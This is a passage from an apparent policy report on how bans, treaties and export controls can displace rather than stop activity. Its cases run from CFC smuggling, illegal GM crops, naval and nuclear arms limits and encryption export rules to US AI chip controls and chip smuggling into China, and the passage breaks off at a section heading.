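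The gap also left one group of countries with a cheap, legal supply and another with customers who badly needed it. In 1987, Americans owned $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on CFCs, and a motorist would rather pay more for a refill than replace a working air conditioner. According to the Minnesota Daily, a pound of the gas cost less than $2 in Mexico or India and $13 to $20 on the American black market. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates the trade undercover, reports an even larger price difference in the European Union, where gas that cost $2 a kilogram in China sold for $35.

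Estimates of how much gas smugglers moved vary considerably. American officials told reporters that 20 million pounds, or about 9,000 tonnes, had entered the country illegally in a single year. They had confiscated 1.5 million pounds by then. For Europe, the Environmental Investigation Agency quotes industry analysts' guesses of 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. Worldwide, Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* gives 20,000 tonnes a year, while *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by the European industry body EFCTC, gives up to 38,000 in the mid-1990s.

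Whether that counts as a large black market depends on the comparison. Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy* reports that smuggled gas met as much as 30 percent of American demand, but demand had shrunk greatly by then. The Indian magazine also describes a more careful estimate for Europe, made by a company with about a third of the market there. The company calculated total sales from its own share and subtracted everything that legal production, stockpiles and recycling could have supplied. That left 8,000 tonnes unaccounted for in 1995 and 6,500 in 1996.

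Down To Earth also puts the output of Du Pont and other producers at 800,000 tonnes in 1987, before the controls, and 156,000 tonnes about a decade later. On that basis, the worldwide black market was 2.5 to 5 percent of the legal market it replaced. American industry had used about a third of the world's CFCs, or about 270,000 tonnes, and the 9,000 tonnes smuggled were a little over 3 percent of that. The 30 percent figure is the smugglers' share of sales to the remaining customers, so the smaller figures are closer to the displacement rate.

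Smuggling could hardly have made the CFC ban backfire. A tonne of CFC does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it is released, so k equals h, and total harm would have risen only if the illegal trade had grown larger than the old legal one. Chinese production did grow, from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996. Some of the increase went to smugglers and some to new Chinese refrigerators that the treaty allowed. Even if all of the increase had been displaced from other producers, it would have replaced only about 6 percent of the 644,000 tonnes they had stopped making.

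Enforcement seems to have helped. The United States set up a joint taskforce in 1995, and courts convicted 119 people of smuggling between 1998 and mid-2003. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to license imports and exports. The Environmental Investigation Agency thinks prosecutions had become a real deterrent in the United States by the late 1990s, though demand would also have dropped as people scrapped old equipment.

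The trade then moved to developing countries, whose own limits began in 1999. Smugglers brought an estimated 880 tonnes into India between early 1999 and mid-2000, or 12 percent of the country's annual consumption. European limits on HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, later created another black market. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that it was 20 to 30 percent as large as the legal trade in 2021.

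Buyers on this market couldn't be sure what they were getting. When customs officers in the Philippines tested one shipment in 2003, they found a mixture of four kinds of refrigerant, including a flammable hydrocarbon. A mechanic who trusted the label could have ruined a customer's air conditioner or started a fire.

### The return of CFC-11

One of these gases, CFC-11, went mainly into insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so emissions should have kept falling as the old foam gradually released its gas. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had risen instead, from 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 plus or minus 5,000. The amount in the air declined only about half as fast after 2012 as before.

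A change in air currents high in the atmosphere could also have slowed the decline and, judging by simulations, might account for up to half of the calculated increase in emissions. It could not explain the whole increase, because the difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which points to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to arrive together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues also considered whether the gas was coming from old foam in demolished buildings, but the foam would have had to release it twice as fast as 15 years earlier. They concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

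The following year, scientists using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then the Chinese government had begun a crackdown. *Crackdown on illegal CFCs*, from the Australian trade association VASA, reports that officials investigated 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in samples from ten of them and shut down two illegal production sites. Officials recovered about 30 tonnes of the gas, less than a day's worth of the extra emissions, so most producers must have escaped notice or stopped on their own. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before 2012, which means that many producers did stop.

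Emissions of CFC-11 peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, when production was legal. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year is less than 4 percent of that. The Environmental Investigation Agency gives a larger estimate of 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes from illegal production between 2012 and 2019, or an average of 4 to 16 percent of the peak each year. The estimates probably differ in part because Montzka and colleagues compared emissions with their earlier level, although emissions should have kept falling without the illegal factories.

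EFCTC points out that the extra gas added only about 1 percent to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere. Montzka and colleagues calculate that it slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22 percent. Both figures can be right, since the first measures the amount of chlorine and the second its rate of decline. The ozone layer would have recovered noticeably later if violations of the ban had continued for decades.

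### Cotton seed in Gujarat

Scientists could detect the illegal CFC-11 because the gas escapes into the air. Unapproved seed is much harder to notice, since a field of genetically modified cotton looks like any other cotton field.

Bt cotton contains a gene from a soil bacterium that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, the crop's worst pest in India. Indian law requires biosafety regulators to approve such plants before anyone sells them. In 1997 a joint venture between the Indian seed company Mahyco and the American company Monsanto began safety tests. At the end of 2001, a few months before the regulators approved the venture's seed, officials discovered that farmers in the state of Gujarat were already growing Bt cotton. A local firm, Navbharat Seeds, had registered the variety, which contained Monsanto's gene, as an ordinary hybrid.

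After the Indian government barred Navbharat from the cotton seed business and prosecuted it, other producers multiplied the illegal transgenic seed, according to *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, 2011). The paper's estimates of the area planted with illegal seed are rough and based on industry sources and newspaper reports.

| Year | Approved Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal as a share of approved |
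|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 133% |
| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 278% |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 160% |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 154% |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 45% |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 19% |

At its peak in 2005, illegal seed covered between a fifth and a quarter of Indian cotton land, most of which had been growing ordinary cotton.

Unlike the smuggled paraffin, the illegal cotton seed was cheaper than the legal kind. In a 2004 survey of 160 growers, illegal hybrid seed cost 1,148 rupees an acre and approved seed cost 1,489. The illegal producers paid no licence fees and ran little risk of punishment. The approved seed came from a single supplier, because no rival's gene had passed the tests, and until 2006 that supplier charged four times the price of ordinary hybrids. The illegal seed also yielded at least as much cotton, at 1,148 kilograms an acre against 999 for approved seed and 653 for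 ordinary hybrids, though these figures cover only one season.

Ramaswami and colleagues argue that Gujarat could have acted against illegal cotton seed without policing millions of small farmers. Workers have to pollinate hybrid cotton by hand, so the seed came from a limited number of skilled growers and companies, which the state could have raided. The researchers think Gujarat's politicians chose not to because farmers liked the seed and local producers had influence. In neighbouring Maharashtra, which had no such producers, illegal seed did not spread widely.

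The illegal share dropped after 2005, as regulators approved more varieties and state governments forced the price of legal seed down by half. Cheaper legal seed probably did more than policing to shrink the black market. Illegal varieties still covered 60 percent of the cotton area in a 2007 survey of 200 Gujarat growers, however.

The illegal plants carried the same gene that regulators had already tested, so the immediate danger was small, but regulators could no longer control how much insect poison the plants produced. About a fifth of the cotton area in the 2004 survey was planted with second-generation seed from Navbharat's hybrid, which is cheaper but less uniform, and some of those plants may have produced less of the poison. A weak dose lets the hardier bollworms survive and breed, which can lead to resistance. To slow this down, the rules require farmers to plant a strip of ordinary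 cotton, where bollworms without resistance can live and mate with resistant ones.

In 2010 Monsanto reported that the pink bollworm had become resistant to Bt cotton in parts of Gujarat. Illegal seed may have contributed, but hardly any of the farmers surveyed had planted refuge strips of non-Bt cotton, whether their seed was legal or not.

### Soybeans in southern Brazil

In September 1998, Brazil's regulators approved Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybeans, which survive a common weedkiller. Consumer and environmental groups went to court because nobody had carried out a formal environmental impact assessment, and judges suspended the approval before anyone could plant the beans legally. By then Argentine farmers were growing them on a large scale, and Brazilians smuggled the seed across the border.

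Estimates of how much of Brazil's soybean crop was genetically modified vary, which is not surprising, since farmers who were breaking the law had little reason to report what they grew. Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003) quotes a government figure of 6 million tonnes out of a harvest of 49 million, or 12 percent. *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf, 2003), a report for the US Congress, gives American estimates of 10 to 20 percent nationwide and 80 percent in Rio Grande do Sul, the southernmost state. *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy in Brazil* (Franke, Greco and colleagues, 2009) cites a higher figure, 30 percent, as early as 2001.

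Brazil's government gave in gradually. Schnepf reports that even the environment minister, who opposed modified soybeans, accepted that strict enforcement would mean burning the crop and sending growers to prison for one to three years. China, a major customer, had also begun to refuse modified soybeans unless the exporting country had approved them. Presidential decrees in 2003 allowed farmers to sell what they had grown and to plant again, and a biosafety law settled the beans' legal status in 2005. By 2007, modified beans covered 66 percent of the country's soybean area.

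If farmers would have reached that level without the court case, the ban kept modified beans off more than half of the land where they would otherwise have grown. Illegal planting of 12 to 30 percent then implies a displacement rate of 0.18 to 0.45. For the ban to have increased environmental harm, an illegal field would have had to do two to five and a half times as much harm as a legal one.

There is some reason to think illegal fields were riskier, though not by much. The 1998 approval had required Monsanto to study weeds, insects and soil microbes around the crop, watch for the gene spreading to wild plants, and report every year. It also allowed government experts to inspect the sites. The judges suspended these conditions along with the approval, so for about five years Brazilian farmers grew the beans without any of this monitoring.

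## Arms limits that shifted the competition or drove it into secrecy

Unlike smugglers and growers of illegal seed, governments that sign an arms treaty can often get around its limits legally, because they remain free to compete in anything the treaty doesn't cover.

*Redirection* occurs when a limit on one measured quantity shifts effort to another that isn't limited. If a town allows each household only one wood stove, some households will buy a stove three times the size. *Concealment* occurs when a ban leads people to continue a programme in secret. If the town bans stoves altogether, a few households may burn wood at night, and neighbours who trust the ban may leave their windows open. Concealment can therefore allow an activity to continue while leaving the people it threatens less prepared for it.

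### Battleships, cruisers and aircraft carriers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Most of the signatories had more than that, so they scrapped ships and saved money, as their politicians had hoped. The treaty effectively stopped the construction of new battleships for a decade.

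The Washington Naval Treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, a country could build as many cruisers as it liked if none displaced more than 10,000 tons. The treaty also limited their guns to eight inches. Navies began building cruisers up to those limits, and naval architects tried to fit as much power as possible into 10,000 tons. Pen and Sword Books' *Warships After Washington* describes this shift towards large cruisers as the treaty's best-known effect on ship design.

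The competition in heavy cruisers was smaller than the competition in capital ships that it replaced. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty set a ceiling of 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Eighteen 10,000-ton cruisers total 180,000 tons, about a third of the American allowance for capital ships. The treaty also closed other gaps by limiting destroyers and submarines. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the limits as 150,000 tons of destroyers each for the United States and Britain and 105,500 for Japan, and 52,700 tons of submarines for each of the three.

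Aircraft carriers are a less clear case of redirection, because the 1922 treaty limited them too. It allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each and Japan 81,000. It also limited each carrier to ten eight-inch guns, to stop countries from adding a flight deck to a battleship and calling it a carrier. But countries could turn unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons instead of scrapping them. The U.S. Navy calls this "a perhaps unintended consequence" of the limits on battleships. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga* (Naval Gazing, 2018). At 33,000 tons each, the two American conversions would have used nearly half of the country's carrier allowance.

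In December 1941 the *Akagi* and *Kaga* took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, and carriers proved more important than battleships in the Pacific war. This is weak evidence that the treaty backfired, because Britain, Japan and the United States were all working on carriers before it and could have built as many as they wanted without it. The treaty probably brought forward a few large carriers while limiting the total. Japan had also not been bound by the naval limits since it withdrew from them at the end of 1936, five years before the attack.

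### Nuclear tests go underground

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested most of their weapons in the open air, and the wind carried radioactive debris around the world. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no debris crossed the testing country's borders.

The negotiators knew about this gap. They had spent years arguing about how to detect underground explosions, which can resemble small earthquakes. According to *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three on-site inspections a year, while the United States and Britain wanted the number to depend on how many suspicious events there were. The negotiators settled for banning the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

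The number of nuclear tests did not fall after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, from the Arms Control Association, counts an average of 45 tests a year worldwide from 1951 to 1962 and 60 a year from 1964 to 1975. These averages include France and China, which never signed the treaty, and the earlier one also includes a moratorium in 1959 and 1960. For the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain alone, excluding the moratorium years, the average was 54 a year both before and after the treaty.

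By that measure, the displacement rate was about 1, but the result depends on which years are compared. The worldwide total rose from 24 tests in 1955 to 116 in 1958, and reached 178 in 1962, the highest annual total ever. The treaty reduced testing considerably if it prevented more years like 1962, but made little difference if 1962 was a burst after a long pause or a rush to finish before a ban.

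Fallout, by contrast, declined steeply. The United Nations committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) that the average person's annual dose from atmospheric tests peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. By the 1990s the dose from tests was below 0.006 millisieverts, a drop of about 95 percent. France and China contributed to the drop by ending their atmospheric tests, in 1974 and 1980 respectively. Underground tests seldom release radioactive material, although some have vented a good deal of it.

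The number of tests is also a poor guide to fallout because a few very large bombs produced much of it. Of the more than 500 atmospheric explosions, the 25 largest accounted for nearly two thirds of the total explosive power. The three signatories could test underground as often as they had tested before and still release only a tiny fraction of the debris.

Whether moving tests underground mattered depends on which harm the treaty was supposed to reduce. For fallout, the harm done by each displaced test (k) was close to zero, so the treaty was a great success. But an underground test was nearly as useful as one in the air for developing new weapons, so the treaty did little to limit their development. It may even have delayed a complete ban, since people who no longer worried about radioactive milk had less reason to protest against testing.

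A 1974 treaty limited the size of American and Soviet underground nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned all nuclear tests. The later treaty has never entered into force because it lacks ratification by nine of the states that must ratify it, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Still, the Arms Control Association's tally, last reviewed in October 2025, lists only ten tests since 1996, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty.

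### More warheads on the same missiles

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited defences against missiles, and a five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, gives the ceilings as 1,054 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 656 missiles on submarines for the United States, and 1,607 ICBMs and 740 missiles on submarines for the Soviet Union.

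The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Engineers had recently developed the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), which lets one missile drop several warheads on different targets. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974.

By 1975 the United States had put up to three warheads on each of 550 missiles and kept one on each of the other 504. That made 2,154 warheads on the same 1,054 launchers. The new Soviet missiles were larger and carried four, six or eight warheads, and later ten. The table includes warheads on submarines and bombers as well as ICBMs.

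| | 1972 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| American ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| Soviet ICBM launchers | about 1,500 | about 1,400 |
| American strategic warheads | 5,700 | 9,200 |
| Soviet strategic warheads | 2,550 | 7,488 |

Soviet warheads nearly tripled in eight years, while the number of Soviet land-based launchers fell slightly. Norris and Cochran (1997) supply the Soviet figures in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*. They say the American warhead figures, which come from the Defense Department, are probably too low.

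Multiple warheads also made a surprise attack look more attractive. Planners assumed that an attacker would aim two warheads at each missile silo, so destroying the 1,054 American silos would take 2,108 warheads. The Soviet Union would have needed more ICBMs than it owned if each carried one warhead, but only 211 if each carried ten. In the late 1970s American commentators warned of such an attack by about 210 missiles, and called the coming years a "window of vulnerability".

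Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to show that the danger was much smaller than it seemed. American intelligence believed that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of a target. Soviet tests showed 350 to 400 metres, a big difference when the target is a hardened silo. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. Some projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but Podvig's data for 1985 add up to a little over 6,000. Fear of the Soviet missiles still helped persuade the United States to build a new generation of its own.

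### Did SALT I cause the growth in warheads?

The sequence of events suggests that SALT I mostly failed to stop MIRV development that was already under way, though Kieninger argues that the agreement "spurred the arms race". President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, and the first flight test took place in August 1968, before the talks began. According to Podvig's records, Soviet designers started work on their three new missiles in 1969 and 1970. Both countries would almost certainly have deployed MIRVs without the agreement.

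Without the freeze, the Soviet Union might also have had more missiles to carry warheads. It had been adding about 200 ICBMs a year. At that rate, it would have built another 1,000 during the five-year freeze, enough to carry 6,000 warheads at six per missile. That is an extreme case, since the Soviet government had other uses for the money and had already decided to concentrate on better-protected missiles. But any realistic comparison has to include some extra launchers, so the freeze may have kept the number of warheads lower than it would otherwise have been.

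A better criticism is that the negotiators missed a chance to ban MIRVs. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, so each side could have checked a ban on testing without sending inspectors. Once a country had finished its tests, nobody could tell from outside whether its missiles carried one warhead or several. The chance therefore lasted only until the American tests were complete. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, urged President Richard Nixon's government to stop testing before then. He warned that limits that leave some weapons unrestricted "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

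Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted to keep the American lead in MIRVs. An American briefing paper, *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), presents it as an advantage that the agreement would slow Soviet programmes without limiting the American one. The United States offered a ban on MIRV testing, but tied it to on-site inspections that it knew the Soviet Union would refuse, according to the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009). The offer would also have let the United States keep producing MIRVs, which it had already tested. A speaker in a WGBH interview recalls that the American delegation asked to add a ban on production, and that Washington refused.

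In 1974 Kissinger said he regretted not having "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon doubts that Kissinger was being candid, since everyone involved had known what would follow. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later defended MIRVs as a cheap way to modernise when Congress did not want to pay for more missiles. That is a fair point about cost, but MIRVs also gave each side more reason to strike first. William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, thought that refusing a ban had damaged American security, but he also doubted that Nixon could have got a ban past the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to accept it.

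Later agreements slowly closed the gap. The SALT II treaty of 1979 put loose limits on missiles with multiple warheads, and the START treaty of 1991 was the first to limit the number of warheads. Norris and Cochran's count of Soviet and then Russian strategic warheads peaks at 11,540 in 1989 and falls to about 7,250 by 1996, though the collapse of the Soviet Union contributed heavily to the decline.

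### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In July 1969 Britain proposed an international ban on biological weapons. That November Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions.

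The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but greatly enlarged its secret weapons programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the programme eventually included five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines for civilians. Foreign governments did not learn the full extent of the programme until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

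The convention probably did not cause this growth. The Soviet leadership approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, although by then it knew what the treaty would say and that it would bind its rivals. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a programme driven by powerful new biotechnologies, including recombinant DNA, which would have appealed strongly to military planners with or without a treaty. The United States had also given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so any advantage in being the only superpower with them did not depend on the convention.

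There is better evidence that the convention gave the programme cover. A country that had signed could present a laboratory holding dangerous germs as a vaccine institute, and inspectors had no right to enter. Soviet military research was secret anyway, so the treaty may have added only a little to the deception. It probably did more to reassure other governments, which had less reason to prepare for weapons that the Soviet Union had formally renounced.

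Without inspections, people on both sides misjudged what the other was doing. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, later wrote that Soviet scientists had not believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and assumed the Americans were still working on them in secret. A treaty with inspections might have shown them that the renunciation was real.

Secrecy also made accidents harder to deal with. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. An open weapons programme could have had the same accident, but doctors could more easily have found out what their patients had breathed in.

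The convention failed to stop the Soviet programme, the largest of its kind, and probably helped to hide it, but it seems unlikely to have backfired. Without the convention, the Soviet programme would probably not have been smaller, and other countries would probably not have been so much better prepared that the difference outweighed any good the treaty did elsewhere. A treaty with inspections would have been better, but the Soviet Union had resisted inspections in the test-ban talks and would probably have refused to sign. The realistic alternative was no treaty, which would have left the Soviet Union free to develop the same weapons and other countries free to copy it.

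### Choosing what to count

Negotiators tend to limit what they can count from a distance. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show how many warheads each missile carries, so SALT I limited launchers. The choice of what to count also shapes the political debate. American critics complained that SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, but according to Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, they overlooked a large American lead in warheads and aircraft.

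The weapons or parts that are easiest to count are often not the ones that cause the harm. Inspections allow a treaty to limit something that causes it more directly, as START did with warheads, but governments have to let the inspectors in. Governments face the same choice with artificial intelligence. A limit on training compute could push effort into better algorithms or secret projects, though chips are easier to check than software, as Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

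When inspections are impossible, it helps to impose limits early, while the work is still visible. A ban on MIRV flight tests would have been enforceable in 1969 but nearly useless a few years later. It also helps to write the rule in terms of the harm itself. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited underground tests that sent debris across a border, so governments that complied could keep testing underground without exposing neighbouring countries to fallout.

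## Export controls and the growth of foreign alternatives

An export control binds only the sellers in one country, unlike an arms treaty, which binds every government that signs it. Customers those sellers can no longer serve can find another supplier or build up one of their own.

Suppose a town makes the best stoves in the region and stops selling them to a rival town, which used to buy 100 a year. The rival has a small workshop that can make ten in the first year. The stoves are poor, but people have no choice, so the workshop sells them all and uses the money to increase its output by half each year. Its output passes 100 in the seventh year. By then the rival has gone without about 390 stoves, and the first town has lost six years of sales and gained a competitor. If the workshop had doubled its output every year, it would have passed 100 in the fifth year, after a shortfall of 250.

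Most of an export control's benefits come before most of its harms, so the net effect depends on how long the foreign alternative takes to mature. It also depends on what the rival country would have done anyway. If its government had already decided to subsidise a domestic producer, the control caused only part of that producer's growth. The exporting country also loses influence, because it can't threaten to cut off a customer that no longer needs its supplies.

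### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, the US government let companies export it freely only if the keys were short enough for intelligence agencies to find by trying every possibility. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to find this way as a 40-bit key. A German bank had little reason to buy the weakened American version if a local company could sell it a strong one.

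By 1999 foreign buyers had many encryption products to choose from. A team at George Washington University had collected information on 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016). The team's own report, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), describes development as spreading to more countries.

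Nobody knows how many of the 805 products existed because of the controls. The internet was growing quickly, and Hoffman and colleagues connect that with the growth in encryption for email and private networks, so foreign programmers would have written much of this software anyway. The count also doesn't show how many people used each product. The U.S. Department of Commerce argued in 2001 that a core group of industry leaders still supplied much of the world's cryptography, and that most of the new producers were in friendly countries. The department was defending its own rules, though, and the government had dropped most of the limits on ordinary commercial products the year before.

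The controls also did harm that nobody noticed for years. Many companies wanted to sell one product everywhere, so they included both strong encryption settings and deliberately weak ones for export. The weak settings stayed in much software after the law no longer required them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using these settings, then read or alter the traffic between them. This put American users at risk as well as foreign ones. Anyone assessing the controls in 2001 would have missed this harm, which this report classes as a side effect rather than displacement.

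### Satellites without American parts

In 1998 Congress reclassified all satellites and their parts as weapons for export purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. The law followed an outcry over American companies that had advised Chinese engineers after failed rocket launches. The stricter rules took effect in March 1999. Because they covered parts, a European company that put even one American part in a satellite needed American permission to launch it from China.

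The American share of the market for commercial satellites then dropped from 73 to 27 percent, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*. The Space Review reports that in 2003 the operator Arabsat bought two satellites from Astrium, a European company, instead of its usual builder, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also gave Astrium an order because it was tired of the paperwork. The magazine puts the loss to the American economy at $1.5 billion to $3 billion.

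Much of the fall in market share probably had other causes. American manufacturers had done unusually well in the late 1990s by building large fleets for satellite-phone companies such as Iridium and Globalstar, both of which had gone bankrupt by early 2002. The telecoms crash reduced orders everywhere, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger firms. A report from CSIS, a Washington research institute, lists foreign competitors and the worldwide spread of satellite technology among the forces reshaping the industry. Market shares also vary widely from year to year because the market is so small. If operators order 20 large satellites in a year, Arabsat's two account for ten percentage points. The Aerospace Industries Association represents the manufacturers, so it had an incentive to blame the rules for the whole drop.

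None of those causes explains why European companies stopped using American parts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a satellite with no American components that the European operator Eutelsat had booked on a Chinese rocket for 2010. The Chinese launch bid was as much as 40 percent below those of Western competitors, so a customer could save a lot of money by avoiding American parts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008) reports a CSIS study's finding that the smaller American suppliers suffered most. Those are the companies that would lose business if foreign builders were avoiding American parts.

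The satellite rules therefore caused some of the decline, though nobody has measured how much. They kept American satellites off Chinese rockets but also encouraged European companies to build satellites that China could launch. The alternative matured within a few years because Europe already had a complete satellite industry. The US government moved most commercial satellites off the weapons list in 2014.

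### What the chip controls cover

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. Most of the chips developers want come from the American company Nvidia, whose H100 is the usual unit of comparison. The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, as well as *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory that feed data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working.

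The policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Stopped sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to slower versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and for the trained parameters of some models |
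| April–May 2025 | Required licences for the H20, a weaker chip made for China, and announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Agreed to H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow sales of the much stronger H200, in return for 25 percent |
| November 2026 | Restricted foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule |

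The H200 decision alarmed supporters of the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that if Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception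 for American-owned operators.

The government remains divided over the policy. The Commerce Department normally writes such rules, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites a CNN report that the treasury secretary had confronted the commerce secretary earlier that month.

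These reversals may have weakened the controls more than either a strict or a loose policy would have. A Chinese company that lost its supply of H20s in April and got it back in August had learned that the supply could be cut off again, so it had good reason to pay for a domestic alternative even in years when Nvidia was allowed to sell.

### Smuggled chips

By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that is around 5,000 chips, enough for one medium-sized data centre. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the case as evidence that export controls push demand into illegal supply chains.

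The trade as a whole was probably far larger. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so this equals about a million H100s. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip supply chain, and much of the basis for the estimate is private.

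They also cite public customs records, in which China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Legal trade can add to this gap because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. An ordinary server that goes legally from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. But a price can't show whether a particular shipment had a licence.

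Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If it consisted entirely of $400,000 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's newer chips, it would amount to about 220,000 chips with the computing power of 550,000 H100s. The network the Justice Department identified handled less than 2 percent of that value.

### Chips rented abroad

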